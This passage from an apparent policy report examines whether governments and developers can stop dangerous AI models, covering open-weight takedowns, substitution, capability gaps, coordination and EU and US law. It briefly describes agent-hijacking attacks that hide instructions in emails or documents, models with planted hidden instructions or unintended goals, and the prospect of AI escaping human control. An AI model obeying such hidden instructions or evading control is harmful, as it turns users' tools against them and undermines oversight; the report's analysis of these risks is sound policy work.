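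Hosting very large models also costs money. *Kimi K3 Cubic 2.5Bit*, the Hugging Face page for a second compressed K3, includes a request for donations because storing large files is expensive. Moonshot also has some legal influence over the biggest hosts. Its licence requires a separate agreement from any company that sells access to models and has taken more than $20 million in revenue over 12 months. Moonshot might limit commercial hosting by refusing such agreements, but it would still have no practical way to reach a private copy.

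Models also lose users as they age. Longpre and colleagues say that better or more efficient versions usually arrive well within a year, and they attribute the high download counts of many old models to outdated software that fetches them automatically. Sharma writes that countries that adopt Chinese open models can keep the weights forever but still depend on the developer for the next release. A developer that wants people to leave an old model may therefore do better by publishing a good replacement than by deleting the original. A replacement would do little to stop someone who wants the old model for a particular harmful purpose, because the old one would still work just as well.

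### What happened when developers and hosts withdrew models

In November 2025, Google removed its open-weight model Gemma from AI Studio, a website where developers try out its models, after Senator Marsha Blackburn complained that Gemma had invented an accusation of sexual misconduct against her. Google kept offering the model through its programming interface, and people could still download the weights.

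Hugging Face has removed individual models at the request of others. Its public list of takedown requests from governments and companies had only ten entries by November 2023. According to *Moderating Model Marketplaces* (2023), the company took down models related to the Chinese leader Xi Jinping in 2022 and 2023. One imitated his singing, and staff justified removing it by citing a licence condition on one of the components used to make it. A licence can therefore give a host grounds to remove a derivative, if someone notices the derivative and traces it to its source.

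In February 2023, Meta gave the weights of its LLaMA model only to researchers whose applications it approved. About a week later, someone posted the files on a peer-to-peer network, where users pass pieces of a file directly to one another without a central host. Meta asked websites to remove copies and links, but the weights continued to circulate. Barnett thinks authorities might be able to stop weights from spreading further if a developer has shared them with only a small group, though in LLaMA's case they would have had very little time.

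Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator from 2022, provides the best figures on what happens after a withdrawal. The company Runway deleted its copy from Hugging Face in August 2024, and other people uploaded the model again. Longpre and colleagues ranked the models created on the site between August 2024 and August 2025 by their share of downloads. One copy of Stable Diffusion 1.5 came second, with 2.4%, and another, labelled as an archive, came fifth, with 1.1%. Their combined share of 3.5% was larger than that of the top model, DeepSeek-R1, which had 2.8%. The ranking was meant to exclude old models, but it counted new uploads of them as new. Some of these downloads probably came from software that fetches the model automatically, so they may overstate how many people were still using it.

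## If one model is stopped, do users move to another?

Most people who lose a model could probably switch to another within days, because several companies sell models of similar ability and the best downloadable models are only months behind them. Nobody seems to have measured how many users would switch, though. Good substitutes make it easier to give up a model that is shut down for a fault of its own, but if the reason is something dangerous that rival models can also do, the danger remains after users switch.

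### How much use a shutdown removes

Substitution occurs when users switch to another model because theirs has disappeared. Suppose a model accounts for a share q of all AI use, and a fraction s of that use moves to other models after a shutdown. Total use then falls by q(1 − s). If the model accounts for 20% of all use and 90% of that use moves, total use falls by 0.2 × 0.1, or 2%.

Rivals have to take on the other 18%. They were serving 80% before, so their work grows by 22.5% (18/80), and they may not have the machines for it straight away. The value of s is therefore likely to be lower in the first few days than after a month.

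A high average can also hide a large effect on a particular use. Suppose 95% of the model's use is ordinary work, and 95% of that moves to other models. The other 5% needs an ability that few models have, and only a fifth of it moves. Overall, s is about 91%, so total use falls by less than 2%, but the shutdown has ended 80% of the specialised use, which may be what the government was worried about.

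Market shares are a poor way to estimate s. If a model with 20% of the market disappears and none of its users switch, a rival's share rises from 8% to 10% without it gaining any customers. The OpenRouter figures from June, when OpenAI's share rose as Anthropic's fell, have this problem. A better estimate would need total use before and after the shutdown, with some allowance for growth that would have happened anyway. The programmers who moved from Fable 5 to Opus 4.8 might have behaved differently if Anthropic had withdrawn all its models.

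### What makes models easy to replace

The leading closed models have similar scores. In October 2026, *The Epoch Brief*, a newsletter from the research group Epoch AI, gave Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 169 points each on the group's general index, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon 166 (Mantell and Stewart, 2026). The three-point gap is small on this scale. Google's previous model, from early September, scored 157, nine points below Gemini 4 Argon.

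Switching models often takes little technical work. Many providers accept requests in OpenAI's format, so a programmer may need to change only a web address, an access key and the model's name. Customers of a routing service such as OpenRouter need to change only the model's name.

With open-weight models, a customer who loses one host can often get the identical model from another. These hosts already handle a lot of work. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) reports that the host Fireworks was processing more than 40 trillion tokens a day by August, twice what OpenAI's programming interface had handled at the end of March.

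Prices are falling quickly too. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, estimate that the cost of reaching a given score on a standard test falls about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on a test of PhD-level science for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, the company's GPT-5.6 Luna did equally well for 0.04 cents a question. Other estimates vary widely with the test and the method. Those collected in *The Price of Progress* (2025) range from about threefold a year on one mathematics test to as much as 1,000-fold.

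Falling prices are only weak evidence that AI is a commodity, because better technology could lower them even if there were a single seller. The timing of the price declines is more informative. Roodman and Bye find that prices fall 75-fold a year just after a model first reaches a given score, and 4.7-fold a year two years later. They suggest that the first company to reach a score can briefly charge extra for it, until competitors and better technology bring the price down.

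Open models also have to compete with closed ones that keep getting cheaper, so the economist Alex Tabarrok thinks open models threaten the leading companies less than people assume (*The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, 2026). A comparison by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) provides some evidence for this. It tested the open-weight DeepSeek V4 Pro against GPT-5.4 mini, a small closed model of similar ability. DeepSeek was cheaper on five of seven tests, but its cost ranged from 53% less to 41% more (CAISI, 2026). If either model disappeared, many of its users could switch without paying much extra.

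### What still ties users to a model

Two models with similar scores may not be able to do the same job. Mantell and Stewart describe a trial in which Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks from its own work, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles. None reliably met Epoch's standards. The leading closed models did best on well-defined tasks such as coding and data analysis, while the open-weight models struggled even with those. A company that relied on one of the better models might find that a substitute with a respectable score could not do the work.

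Kannegieter (2025), in *Taking AI Commoditization Seriously*, argued that AI models become a commodity when no company can keep an advantage in performance. This had not happened as of March 2025. If it did, Kannegieter expected developers to compete through the products they build around their models. Such products can keep users from switching even when the models are interchangeable. If a hospital had connected Alder, the hypothetical model from earlier, to its records and trained its staff to use it, switching would mean redoing much of that work and checking that the new model was safe for patients.

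More recent evidence suggests that AI models are becoming interchangeable. Cloutier and colleagues write that DeepSeek's R1, which alarmed investors in January 2025, had found almost no economically valuable use, but that the open-weight models GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and agent tasks that earned Anthropic most of its success.

Only a few companies make the most capable models, and they may have better ones that they have not released. Public rankings cannot show how far ahead any such models are. Ordinary users cannot switch to an unreleased model, but they could soon do so if its developer released it after a competitor's shutdown.

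### The debate over natural monopoly

Some scholars expect the number of AI suppliers to shrink, as it does in a natural monopoly, a market that one company can serve more cheaply than two. Railways are the standard example, since a second company would have to lay its own track before it could carry anyone.

*AI Is not a Natural Monopoly* (Goldstein and Salib, 2026) summarises the legal scholars Tejas Narechania and Ganesh Sitaraman's case for seeing AI as a natural monopoly. Training a leading model is very expensive, but answering one more question costs very little. A company with more users can also collect more data, use it to improve its model and attract still more users. An early lead could then become impossible to overcome.

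Goldstein and Salib reply that the cost of training is small compared with the market. They use rough figures of $1 billion to train GPT-5, $5 billion to run OpenAI's models for its users and more than $13 billion in revenue in 2025. On those figures, one company could serve all these users for $6 billion. Two companies that each trained a model and split the users would spend a total of $7 billion, or 17% more. The second training run is wasteful, but the revenue would easily cover it.

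Goldstein and Salib also argue that following closely behind the leaders is cheap. By one estimate they cite, the cost of training a model of a given ability halves every eight months, so a model that costs $1 billion today would cost about $350 million in a year and $125 million in two. Each further improvement at the top also takes a disproportionate amount of compute, so a developer can save a lot by settling for a slightly weaker model. As for data, they think developers now improve models mainly by having them practise in virtual environments where a computer can check the answers. Having more users helps less with this than it did with earlier methods.

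Goldstein and Salib's main example of a cheap follower is DeepSeek's V3, which they say cost just over $5 million to train, compared with more than $100 million for GPT-4. But that figure leaves out the cost of the research that made V3 possible. Kannegieter reports estimates of many hundreds of millions of dollars for the hardware alone. Goldstein and Salib accept this omission, but reply that others can now repeat the training without paying for the research again.

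The leading AI companies' costs have also risen sharply. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Some of that money pays for serving customers, so the total does not show how large the fixed costs are, but it suggests that a new company would find it very hard to join the leaders.

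The two sides are partly describing different markets. Few companies can afford to build the best model, but many can afford to build one nearly as good some months later. Goldstein and Salib themselves say that companies can charge monopoly prices only for things that no open-weight model can yet do. A true monopoly would make a capability easier to stop, because it would have only one supplier.

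### How far open-weight models trail closed ones

Estimates of how far open-weight models trail closed ones in capability range from about three months to a year. Most measure the time between an open-weight model's release and the release of the first closed model to reach the same score.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives the shortest recent estimate of how far open models lag, using a general index of ability. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026, 64 days after Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same score. By 3 December no open model had done better, so the gap had grown to 93 days. The gap grows daily until someone releases a better open model, so an estimate made just after a release will be smaller than one made just before the next. The leading American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 175 days behind when it came out on 1 December.

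The choice of test can matter even more than the date. V4 Pro was about two months behind closed models according to DeepSeek's own results, but about eight months behind according to CAISI's. On one set of public mathematics problems, V4 Pro scored 97% and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 92%. But on PortBench, an unpublished test of rewriting programs in other programming languages, V4 Pro scored 44%, compared with 60% for Opus 4.6 and 78% for GPT-5.5. Developers cannot train for a test they have never seen. When scores on an easier test are already very high, a better model also has little room to score higher. CAISI chose its tests before it had the results, which makes its estimate more trustworthy than one based on tests the developer selected.

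CAISI combines its test results using a method from educational testing. It assigns each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and assumes that the model's chance of success is 1/(1 + e^−(θ − δ)). A model whose ability equals the task's difficulty succeeds half the time. CAISI then finds the values that best fit all the results and converts the abilities into points. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and V4 Pro 800. With a 460-point lead, GPT-5.5 has more than ten times V4 Pro's odds of solving a given task, so it would succeed over 90% of the time on a task where V4 Pro had an even chance. A lag of eight months can therefore mean a very large difference in ability.

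The gap also varies by subject. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that GLM-5.2, released in June, was about as capable overall as a closed model from the previous December, but matched one from February in hacking. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), put the same model four months behind on short hacking tasks and nearly seven on a long simulated attack. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found a similar gap for the model's successor, GLM-5.3, using a separate index of hacking ability.

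Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* found that the best open models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card were a year or less behind the leading models. These models matter a great deal for shutdowns because people can run them at home.

| Source | Open-weight model | What the test covered | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | General ability | 64 days at release, 93 days a month later |
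| Raschka, December 2026 | Amazon Ergo | General ability | 175 days at release |
| Barry, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | General ability; hacking | About 6 months; about 4 months |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | General ability | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI, 2025 | Best models for a consumer graphics card | General ability | A year or less |

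Whether the gap is shrinking is less clear. AISI's estimate for hacking had been six to ten months through most of 2025. Cloutier and colleagues divide the history of these models into three eras and find that open models matched the first closed model of each era in half the time it took in the era before. But this doesn't measure how far open models trail the current leader, and three eras are limited evidence of a trend.

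*A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* (Dborin, June 2026) extended the trend on one popular index and found that the gap would reach zero on that date. Dborin did not take the prediction very seriously, because the average gap across 18 tests had stayed just under five months. Raschka's figure of 93 days is for 3 December itself. It uses another index from the same company, but it does not suggest that the gap had closed.

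### Kimi K3's hacking tests

A model can score well on a general index but be weak in the ability that a government most wants to stop. In July 2026, after Moonshot announced Kimi K3 but before it released the weights, the British and American institutes jointly tested the model's hacking skills. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it significantly behind the best closed models. On Raschka's general index, K3 was only 95 days behind when its weights came out.

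One test simulated a 32-step attack on a company network of about 20 computers, which the institutes estimated would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most capable American models. In another test, the models had to exploit 41 known flaws in the software that runs code inside the Chrome browser. The best models took full control by running code of their choice in an average of 20 cases, while K3 never did.

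K3 still poses some risk. It completed the whole simulated attack in one of its ten attempts, and its safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this. The two most reliable closed models succeeded in six and seven out of ten attempts, but the institutes had turned off some of the closed models' safeguards to measure their full ability, so the public would have found them less helpful for an attack than their scores suggest. However, no one was defending the simulated network, and the test did not penalise actions that would set off alarms. The institutes called the assessment preliminary, and K3's overall hacking score came from a single benchmark.

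If every leading closed model had disappeared that July, people could still have downloaded a model that occasionally carried out a complete attack on a weak network. They would have lost access to the more reliable models and to those that could exploit the hardest flaws.

In December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that Moonshot's newer model matched Mythos 5 on three new simulated networks with stronger defences. Mythos 5 was one of the two models the American government had restricted in June. By this measure, an open-weight model reached Mythos 5's level of hacking ability about five months after Mythos 5 was released.

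Cost is unlikely to deter many people from using these substitutes. AISI calculated that, at the developers' advertised prices, a long run on the 32-step attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. DeepSeek's model did not get as far through the attack as the others.

### What distillation contributes

Distillation, or training a model on another model's answers, is one way for a developer to catch up. It can save much of the work of discovering how to solve difficult tasks, but the developer still needs a fairly capable model to start with and can copy only what appears in the answers.

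Cloutier and colleagues describe a cycle in which one laboratory makes an advance and the others work out how it was done, a process that distillation speeds up. Kannegieter mentions OpenAI's allegation that DeepSeek improperly copied its models. But followers would get closer to the leading laboratory even without copying, because published research and falling training costs also help them. Nobody has shown how much distillation has narrowed the gap.

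The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain K3's weak hacking results. This is plausible because closed models refuse many hacking requests, so a developer that copied their answers would collect fewer good examples of hacking than of ordinary programming. But in CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 was closer to the leaders in hacking than overall. The pattern of a model's scores is therefore not a reliable sign of whether its developer used distillation.

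Stopping a closed model also stops other developers from collecting new answers from it to train their own models, although they keep the answers they already have. A shutdown soon after release could therefore slow the development of the models that would replace it, but a shutdown after a year of sales would have much less effect.

### A dangerous model or a dangerous ability

How much a shutdown helps depends on whether the danger is specific to one model or shared by every model of similar capability. A model might have a fault that its rivals lack, such as a tendency to encourage self-harm, a hidden instruction that someone planted during training, or goals its developer never intended. Or it might work as its developer intended and be dangerous because of what people can do with it.

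Suppose people send 20 million requests a day to one AI model, and a fault in that model causes one serious incident per million requests, or 20 a day. After the model is shut down, 18 million of those daily requests move to models without the fault. All 20 daily incidents stop, and only two million requests a day go unanswered.

Now suppose people cause the incidents by using the model to attack computers, and rival models are just as good at this. The 18 million requests that move still lead to 18 incidents a day, so the shutdown prevents two a day.

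A shutdown reduces harm by q(h − sh′), where q is the amount of use it stops, s is the share of that use that moves to substitutes, and h and h′ are the rates of harm from the stopped model and its substitutes. If the substitutes are harmless, h′ is zero and all the harm from the model ends. If they are equally dangerous, the reduction is only qh(1 − s). When s is high, withdrawing a faulty model therefore disrupts users little, but withdrawing a model for a dangerous ability that its rivals share prevents little harm. If the substitutes were more dangerous than the original, perhaps because they had weaker safeguards, a shutdown could increase the harm.

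Kannegieter similarly concludes that a developer's safety rules, such as careful testing and refusing dangerous requests, protect people only while users stay with that developer's model. These rules have far less effect once users can get the same performance elsewhere.

When no equivalent exists yet, a shutdown can still delay access to a model's abilities. If open models are five months behind and a government stops a closed model three months after its release, the shutdown might keep the ability unavailable for about two more months. AISI regards the gap as a period in which defenders can use the best closed models to prepare for attacks. A complete shutdown would take those models away from defenders as well. Restricting access to approved organisations, as the American government did with Mythos 5, lets some defenders keep using them.

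A model that gives dangerous help may have faulty safeguards, an ability that every leading model shares, or both. Testing its closest rivals on the same requests is a quick way to find out.

### When substitutes share the fault

The incident figures for a faulty model apply only if its substitutes don't have the same fault. If half of the 18 million requests went to models with that fault, nine incidents a day would continue.

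A stopped model's derivatives are the most likely to share its faults. A compressed or renamed copy has nearly the same weights as the original, so it probably has most of the same faults. A distilled model, which is trained on the original's answers, is less closely related. It may learn the mistakes in those answers, although its own earlier training might prevent or correct some. Even developers that never copy each other may train on the same web pages, and an error or a planted instruction in those pages could affect all their models.

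No one knows how often competing models share serious faults, but they clearly do not share all of them. CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2 included tests of agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email, calendar entry or document to make an agent do something harmful. None of the 31 publicly known attacks that CAISI tried succeeded against GLM-5.2. The model also resisted new attacks that CAISI developed by computer for longer than other open-weight models did, though not for as long as the American closed models. Users who leave a model because it is easy to hijack could therefore become safer or less safe, depending on which model they choose next.

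A developer that withdraws a faulty model could reduce the risk of users moving to another model with the same fault by recommending a replacement it has already tested for that fault. Users who choose for themselves will probably look at price and general ability, and they can't judge from either whether the new model has the fault.

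## Could competing developers agree to stop together?

Competing developers could agree to withhold a dangerous capability, but the agreement would have to cover everyone able to supply it. By December 2026, the leading American developers had publicly called for slower progress, and Anthropic had delayed its next model. Each company could reverse these voluntary steps.

### Why one release is enough

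A capability stays out of public hands only if every developer that has it holds it back, because any one of them can release it by publishing weights or selling access.

Suppose n developers can each build a model with the capability, and each independently holds back with probability p. The chance that they all hold back is pⁿ. If p is 0.9, the chance is 73% for three developers and 35% for ten. For ten developers to have a 90% chance of all holding back, each would have to be about 99% likely to do so. They also have to keep holding back. If each developer has a 0.9 chance of holding back each year, and the years are independent, the chance that three developers all hold back for three years is 0.9⁹, or 39%.

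In practice, developers see much of the same evidence and watch one another, so their decisions are not independent. Suppose there is an 80% chance that a test or an accident convinces them all that the capability is dangerous. Each developer has a 99% chance of holding back if that happens and a 54% chance if it doesn't. Each developer's overall chance of holding back is still 90%, but the chance that all ten do so rises from 35% to 72%. An agreement can have a similar effect, because each developer is more willing to wait if it expects the others to wait too.

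Competition can instead lower the odds that every developer holds back, since a developer gains most from a release when nobody else has made one. In the extreme case, each of ten developers is 90% likely to hold back, but exactly one always releases, so the chance that all ten hold back is zero.

### What a developer loses by stopping alone

Suppose three companies have equal shares of a market, and people use each company's model to cause ten serious incidents a year. One company withdraws its model, and 90% of its use moves to the other two. There are now 29 incidents a year instead of 30, and the company has given up all its sales to prevent one. If two companies withdraw, the third could have 2.8 times as much business as before. All 30 incidents stop only if all three companies withdraw.

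In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of nearly ten AI companies signed an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to lead international work on a way to slow automated AI research (AI developing its own successors) if the danger became acute. The signatories included OpenAI's chief scientist and a co-founder of Anthropic. A Chinese report on the letter, 闻's *OpenAI和Anthropic罕见联手* (2026), calls the companies' position a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by going ahead whatever the others do, although all would be better off if everyone held back.

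The comparison may be too pessimistic. If the companies' leaders believe a disaster would ruin them too, each may prefer to hold back as long as all the others do. They would then mainly need a reliable way to see what their rivals were doing. However, Fortune (2026) reported that Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic in September, saying that the two companies cared more about beating each other and their foreign competitors than about safety.

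A short delay may cost developers less than they fear. On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company had delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and main stage of training, by at least six weeks. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% that day. But one day's share price is weak evidence, and Anthropic kept selling its existing models. Withdrawing a product that customers were paying for would probably cost it far more.

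### Why Anthropic dropped its promise to pause alone

Anthropic once promised to pause AI development regardless of what its competitors did. Its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy set out levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards each would require. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund describe the commitment to pause as part of this policy. According to Semafor, Anthropic would stop training a model that reached a threshold unless it could be certain the model would be safe.

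Anthropic removed this commitment on 24 February 2026 and gave three reasons in its announcement (Anthropic, 2026). First, the thresholds had proved hard to apply. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high. That uncertainty made it harder to persuade other companies and governments to act. Second, American politics had turned against regulation. Third, a company acting alone might be unable to meet the strictest requirements. Anthropic cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that protecting model weights against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies.

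The current text, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), adds an argument about competition. If one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace. The developer that paused would also lose its ability to do safety research on leading models. This argument is strongest when rivals are close behind and pay no attention to the pause. But it is convenient for a company that wants to keep going, and any competitor could make the same argument.

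Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations. If it has a "highly capable" model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will wait until it can make a strong case that the risk of catastrophe is contained, or no longer has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make the same case, it will delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs. A model counts as highly capable if it could replace Anthropic's whole research staff at a competitive cost, or if AI-driven research is doubling the rate of progress.

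These promises don't cover a close race in which at least one competitor is careless. An agreement would be most useful in that situation, and a close race is likely because the leading models score almost the same. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other situations too, and its delay in November shows that it sometimes will. But it has not committed to those pauses, so competitors cannot plan around them.

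On 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". In it, the Center accuses Anthropic of racing to be the first to build self-improving AI while warning that such AI could escape human control. The Center's supporting charges include the February decision and lobbying to weaken safety bills, according to *'Not a safe AI company'* (Constantin, 2026). More than 1,000 people had signed the statement by 24 November, according to *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026).

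*The MisAnthropic Statement* says that Anthropic "quietly weakened its safety pledges". Anthropic did weaken them, but it published its reasons the same day. The signatories include safety researchers who want AI development to stop and accelerationists who want it to go as fast as possible, so the statement is not evidence of broad support for a pause.

The Center had already made a more general criticism in its newsletter, *Department of War, Anthropic, and National Security*. When companies loosen their commitments, AI develops faster, which gives them a reason to loosen their commitments further. Anthropic's reasoning could contribute to this cycle even if the company is right about its own position, because other companies will see its faster progress as a reason not to wait.

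### How far the promises of 2026 bind anyone

The US government has done some of the coordinating. Sobhan reports that President Trump signed an order in June creating a voluntary scheme that lets developers offer the government their most advanced models for up to 30 days before releasing them to trusted partners. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, complied with officials' request to limit GPT-5.6 but said the process was not quite the best one.

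A company can refuse a government request, but that month's export controls on Anthropic had shown what officials could do in response. Officials can also ask several companies to hold back at once, which partly solves the problem of stopping alone. But a request can do little about a foreign developer.

Developers would find it easier to hold back together if they agreed on what was dangerous. A shared framework for judging jailbreaks would let companies and officials apply one standard to all models. They had no such standard in June's dispute over Fable 5. The protocols that Anthropic then agreed to work on with the government could be a start, but they do not require its competitors to judge jailbreaks the same way.

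The companies made their own promises later. On 12 September, Amodei published an essay arguing that developers must improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up (*We Must Pace the Frontier*). Within nine hours, the four biggest AI laboratories had all endorsed a slower pace, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). Altman agreed with Amodei in a reply quoted in *Pacing the frontier* (Reece, 2026), and said that OpenAI would also give independent evaluators the same access as employees.

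The evaluators could be more useful than the endorsements. A company is unlikely to trust a competitor's word that it has slowed down, but it might trust an outsider who can see what the competitor is training. This would work only if the evaluators were free to report a broken promise and the other companies responded.

In November, Anthropic went further on its own and paused the general release of new advanced models, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). It also said it would wait 14 days after training any model that advances the state of the art before using it in research to improve later models. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) describes the wait as an experiment and a first step towards a legal speed limit.

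Nobody outside these companies can enforce these promises, except perhaps investors or customers who feel misled. The promises also concern future models, so they would not remove a capability already on sale.

### The obstacle of competition law

Competition law, called antitrust law in the United States, generally forbids rival companies from agreeing to limit what they sell, because such agreements usually let them raise prices. An agreement to withhold a dangerous model could look much the same to a court, even if the companies had good motives.

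A week after the September endorsements, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and other developers were facing an antitrust suit for allegedly slowing AI together, according to a headline that accompanies 杨's *OpenAI与Anthropic联袂呼吁AI放缓与国际协调*.

A company can usually decide for itself to delay a product, so separate announcements are legally safer than a joint contract. But they give competitors less assurance, because no company has promised the others anything. A law that required every developer to wait would avoid most of this difficulty, since the companies would be obeying the law rather than a private agreement.

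### A small group that may not stay small

An agreement is easier to reach when few people have to join it. *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, an essay on the If Anyone Builds It website, puts the number of people who can substantially improve AI methods in the hundreds or low thousands. Only a few companies can make the chips they need. The essay also mentions a precedent for voluntary restraint, the 1975 Asilomar conference, where biologists agreed not to carry out certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources.

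But the biologists were not selling rival products worth billions of dollars. The essay itself concludes that legal limits are very likely necessary, given the money at stake and how AI companies have behaved.

The number of capable developers also grows as training takes less compute. Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. If a model needs 100,000 chips today, an equally good one would need about 33,000 next year at the slower rate and about 1,700 at the faster one. After two years, it would need about 11,000 or 28. In the earlier example, the chance that all developers hold back is 66% with four developers and 35% with ten.

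An agreement among the four biggest laboratories could slow their followers somewhat by giving them less to copy, but it would not stop them, because followers such as Moonshot and Z.ai do not need American companies' permission to release anything. The agreement could therefore keep a new capability off the market for roughly as long as the others take to catch up, probably months. Keeping it off the market for years would require the followers to join, or governments to stop them.

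### Whether the United States and China could agree

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) opposes a full halt. The essay calls stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first. Amodei argues that the size of the risk depends largely on how carefully people build AI, and says that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely.

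Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thinks the United States should pause AI research as soon as possible. This would gain time and show China that it was serious, and the two countries could then negotiate a slowdown. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, the United States would resume research, but only as fast as needed to stay ahead.

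The disagreement depends heavily on how much time safety work needs, which nobody knows. Amodei says that American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones, so the United States could slow down by at most about that much without losing its lead. Anthropic's six-week delay is about an eighth to a quarter of that lead. If a year of extra work would make advanced AI safe enough, the United States might not need an agreement with China. Lifland expects the work to take many years, in which case an international agreement is probably essential.

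Lifland also reads Amodei as relying mainly on a slowdown within the United States, while admitting that the essay does not say so outright. In September, Amodei and Altman also urged the UN Security Council to coordinate on AI, and Amodei said no leader, company or country could deal with it alone. The day before they spoke, Trump had told the General Assembly that such efforts were a "globalist plot" and the United States would promote AI, not restrict it.

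Barnett is more hopeful about how a deal could be structured than about present politics. The United States and China lead in AI and are the two most powerful countries, so they could agree first and then bring in their allies. This would become harder if more countries built advanced AI or if the two went to war. Each would also want to verify that the other was complying, for example by monitoring its chips, but neither is likely to welcome inspectors at military data centres.

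The best precedent is the START treaties, under which the United States and the Soviet Union allowed intrusive inspections of each other's nuclear sites despite deep distrust. But missiles are much easier to count than copies of a model. Barnett therefore proposes limiting the training of dangerous models, which requires large, visible sites and happens before there are any weights to hide. He doubts that leaders would accept such inspections today, but thinks they might if they saw no other way to avoid a race to catastrophe.

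## Whom can the law order to stop?

The law can reach the company that made a model and most of the large companies that store or run copies of it, but it can do little in practice about someone who already has a private copy. The European Union has the most explicit power. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine a developer that refuses to withdraw or recall a model. The United States has no general law for shutting down an AI model. Its officials have used export controls and informal pressure, which work much better on closed models than on published ones.

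### Developers under European law

Article 93 of the EU's AI Act lets the Commission ask the developer of a general-purpose model (one that can do many kinds of task) to "restrict the making available on the market, withdraw or recall the model". If the developer refuses, the Commission can fine it under Article 101 up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a developer with a turnover of €10 billion, the maximum is €300 million.

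The Act defines "withdrawal" and "recall" only for AI systems, its term for finished products. Withdrawal means any measure that aims to stop further supply, and recall means any measure that aims to get a product back or disable it. If the same definitions apply to models, Moonshot could withdraw Kimi K3 by deleting its own page and ending its agreements with hosts. A recall would also have to aim to get back or disable copies that other people hold. The definition doesn't require the measure to succeed, so a developer might satisfy it by asking everyone to delete the model.

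Open-source developers are exempt from some of the Act's paperwork but not from Article 93. Under Article 53, a developer that publishes its weights under a free and open-source licence does not have to prepare technical documents for regulators or for companies that build on the model. It must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. The exemption does not cover models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations.

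K3 is very probably over that threshold. Training takes roughly six calculations per token for each weight in use, and K3 uses 104 billion weights at a time, so it would reach 10²⁵ calculations after about 16 trillion tokens. Moonshot trained its much smaller Kimi K2 on 15.5 trillion tokens. K3's licence, which requires large hosts to sign a separate agreement, may not count as free and open-source anyway.

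The Commission's power is most useful before or soon after publication. The EU also has a voluntary code of practice for these developers. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, note that the code acknowledges that open-weight models are hard to monitor after release, and concentrates on safeguards beforehand. A Chinese developer with no European business might also ignore a fine, and the Commission would then need help from hosts.

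### American export controls and published weights

The June order to Anthropic relied on export controls, federal rules on moving goods, technology and information across borders. Cremean (2026) puts the Export Control Reform Act at the centre of American policy on exporting AI. The Commerce Department's regulations under that act cover a wide range of technology but exclude anything already public.

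Section 734.7 of the regulations treats technology or software as published once the public can get it without restrictions on passing it on, for example from an open website. Section 734.3 excludes published material from the regulations. A developer may therefore need a licence to send private weights abroad, but nobody needs one once the developer has posted them openly.

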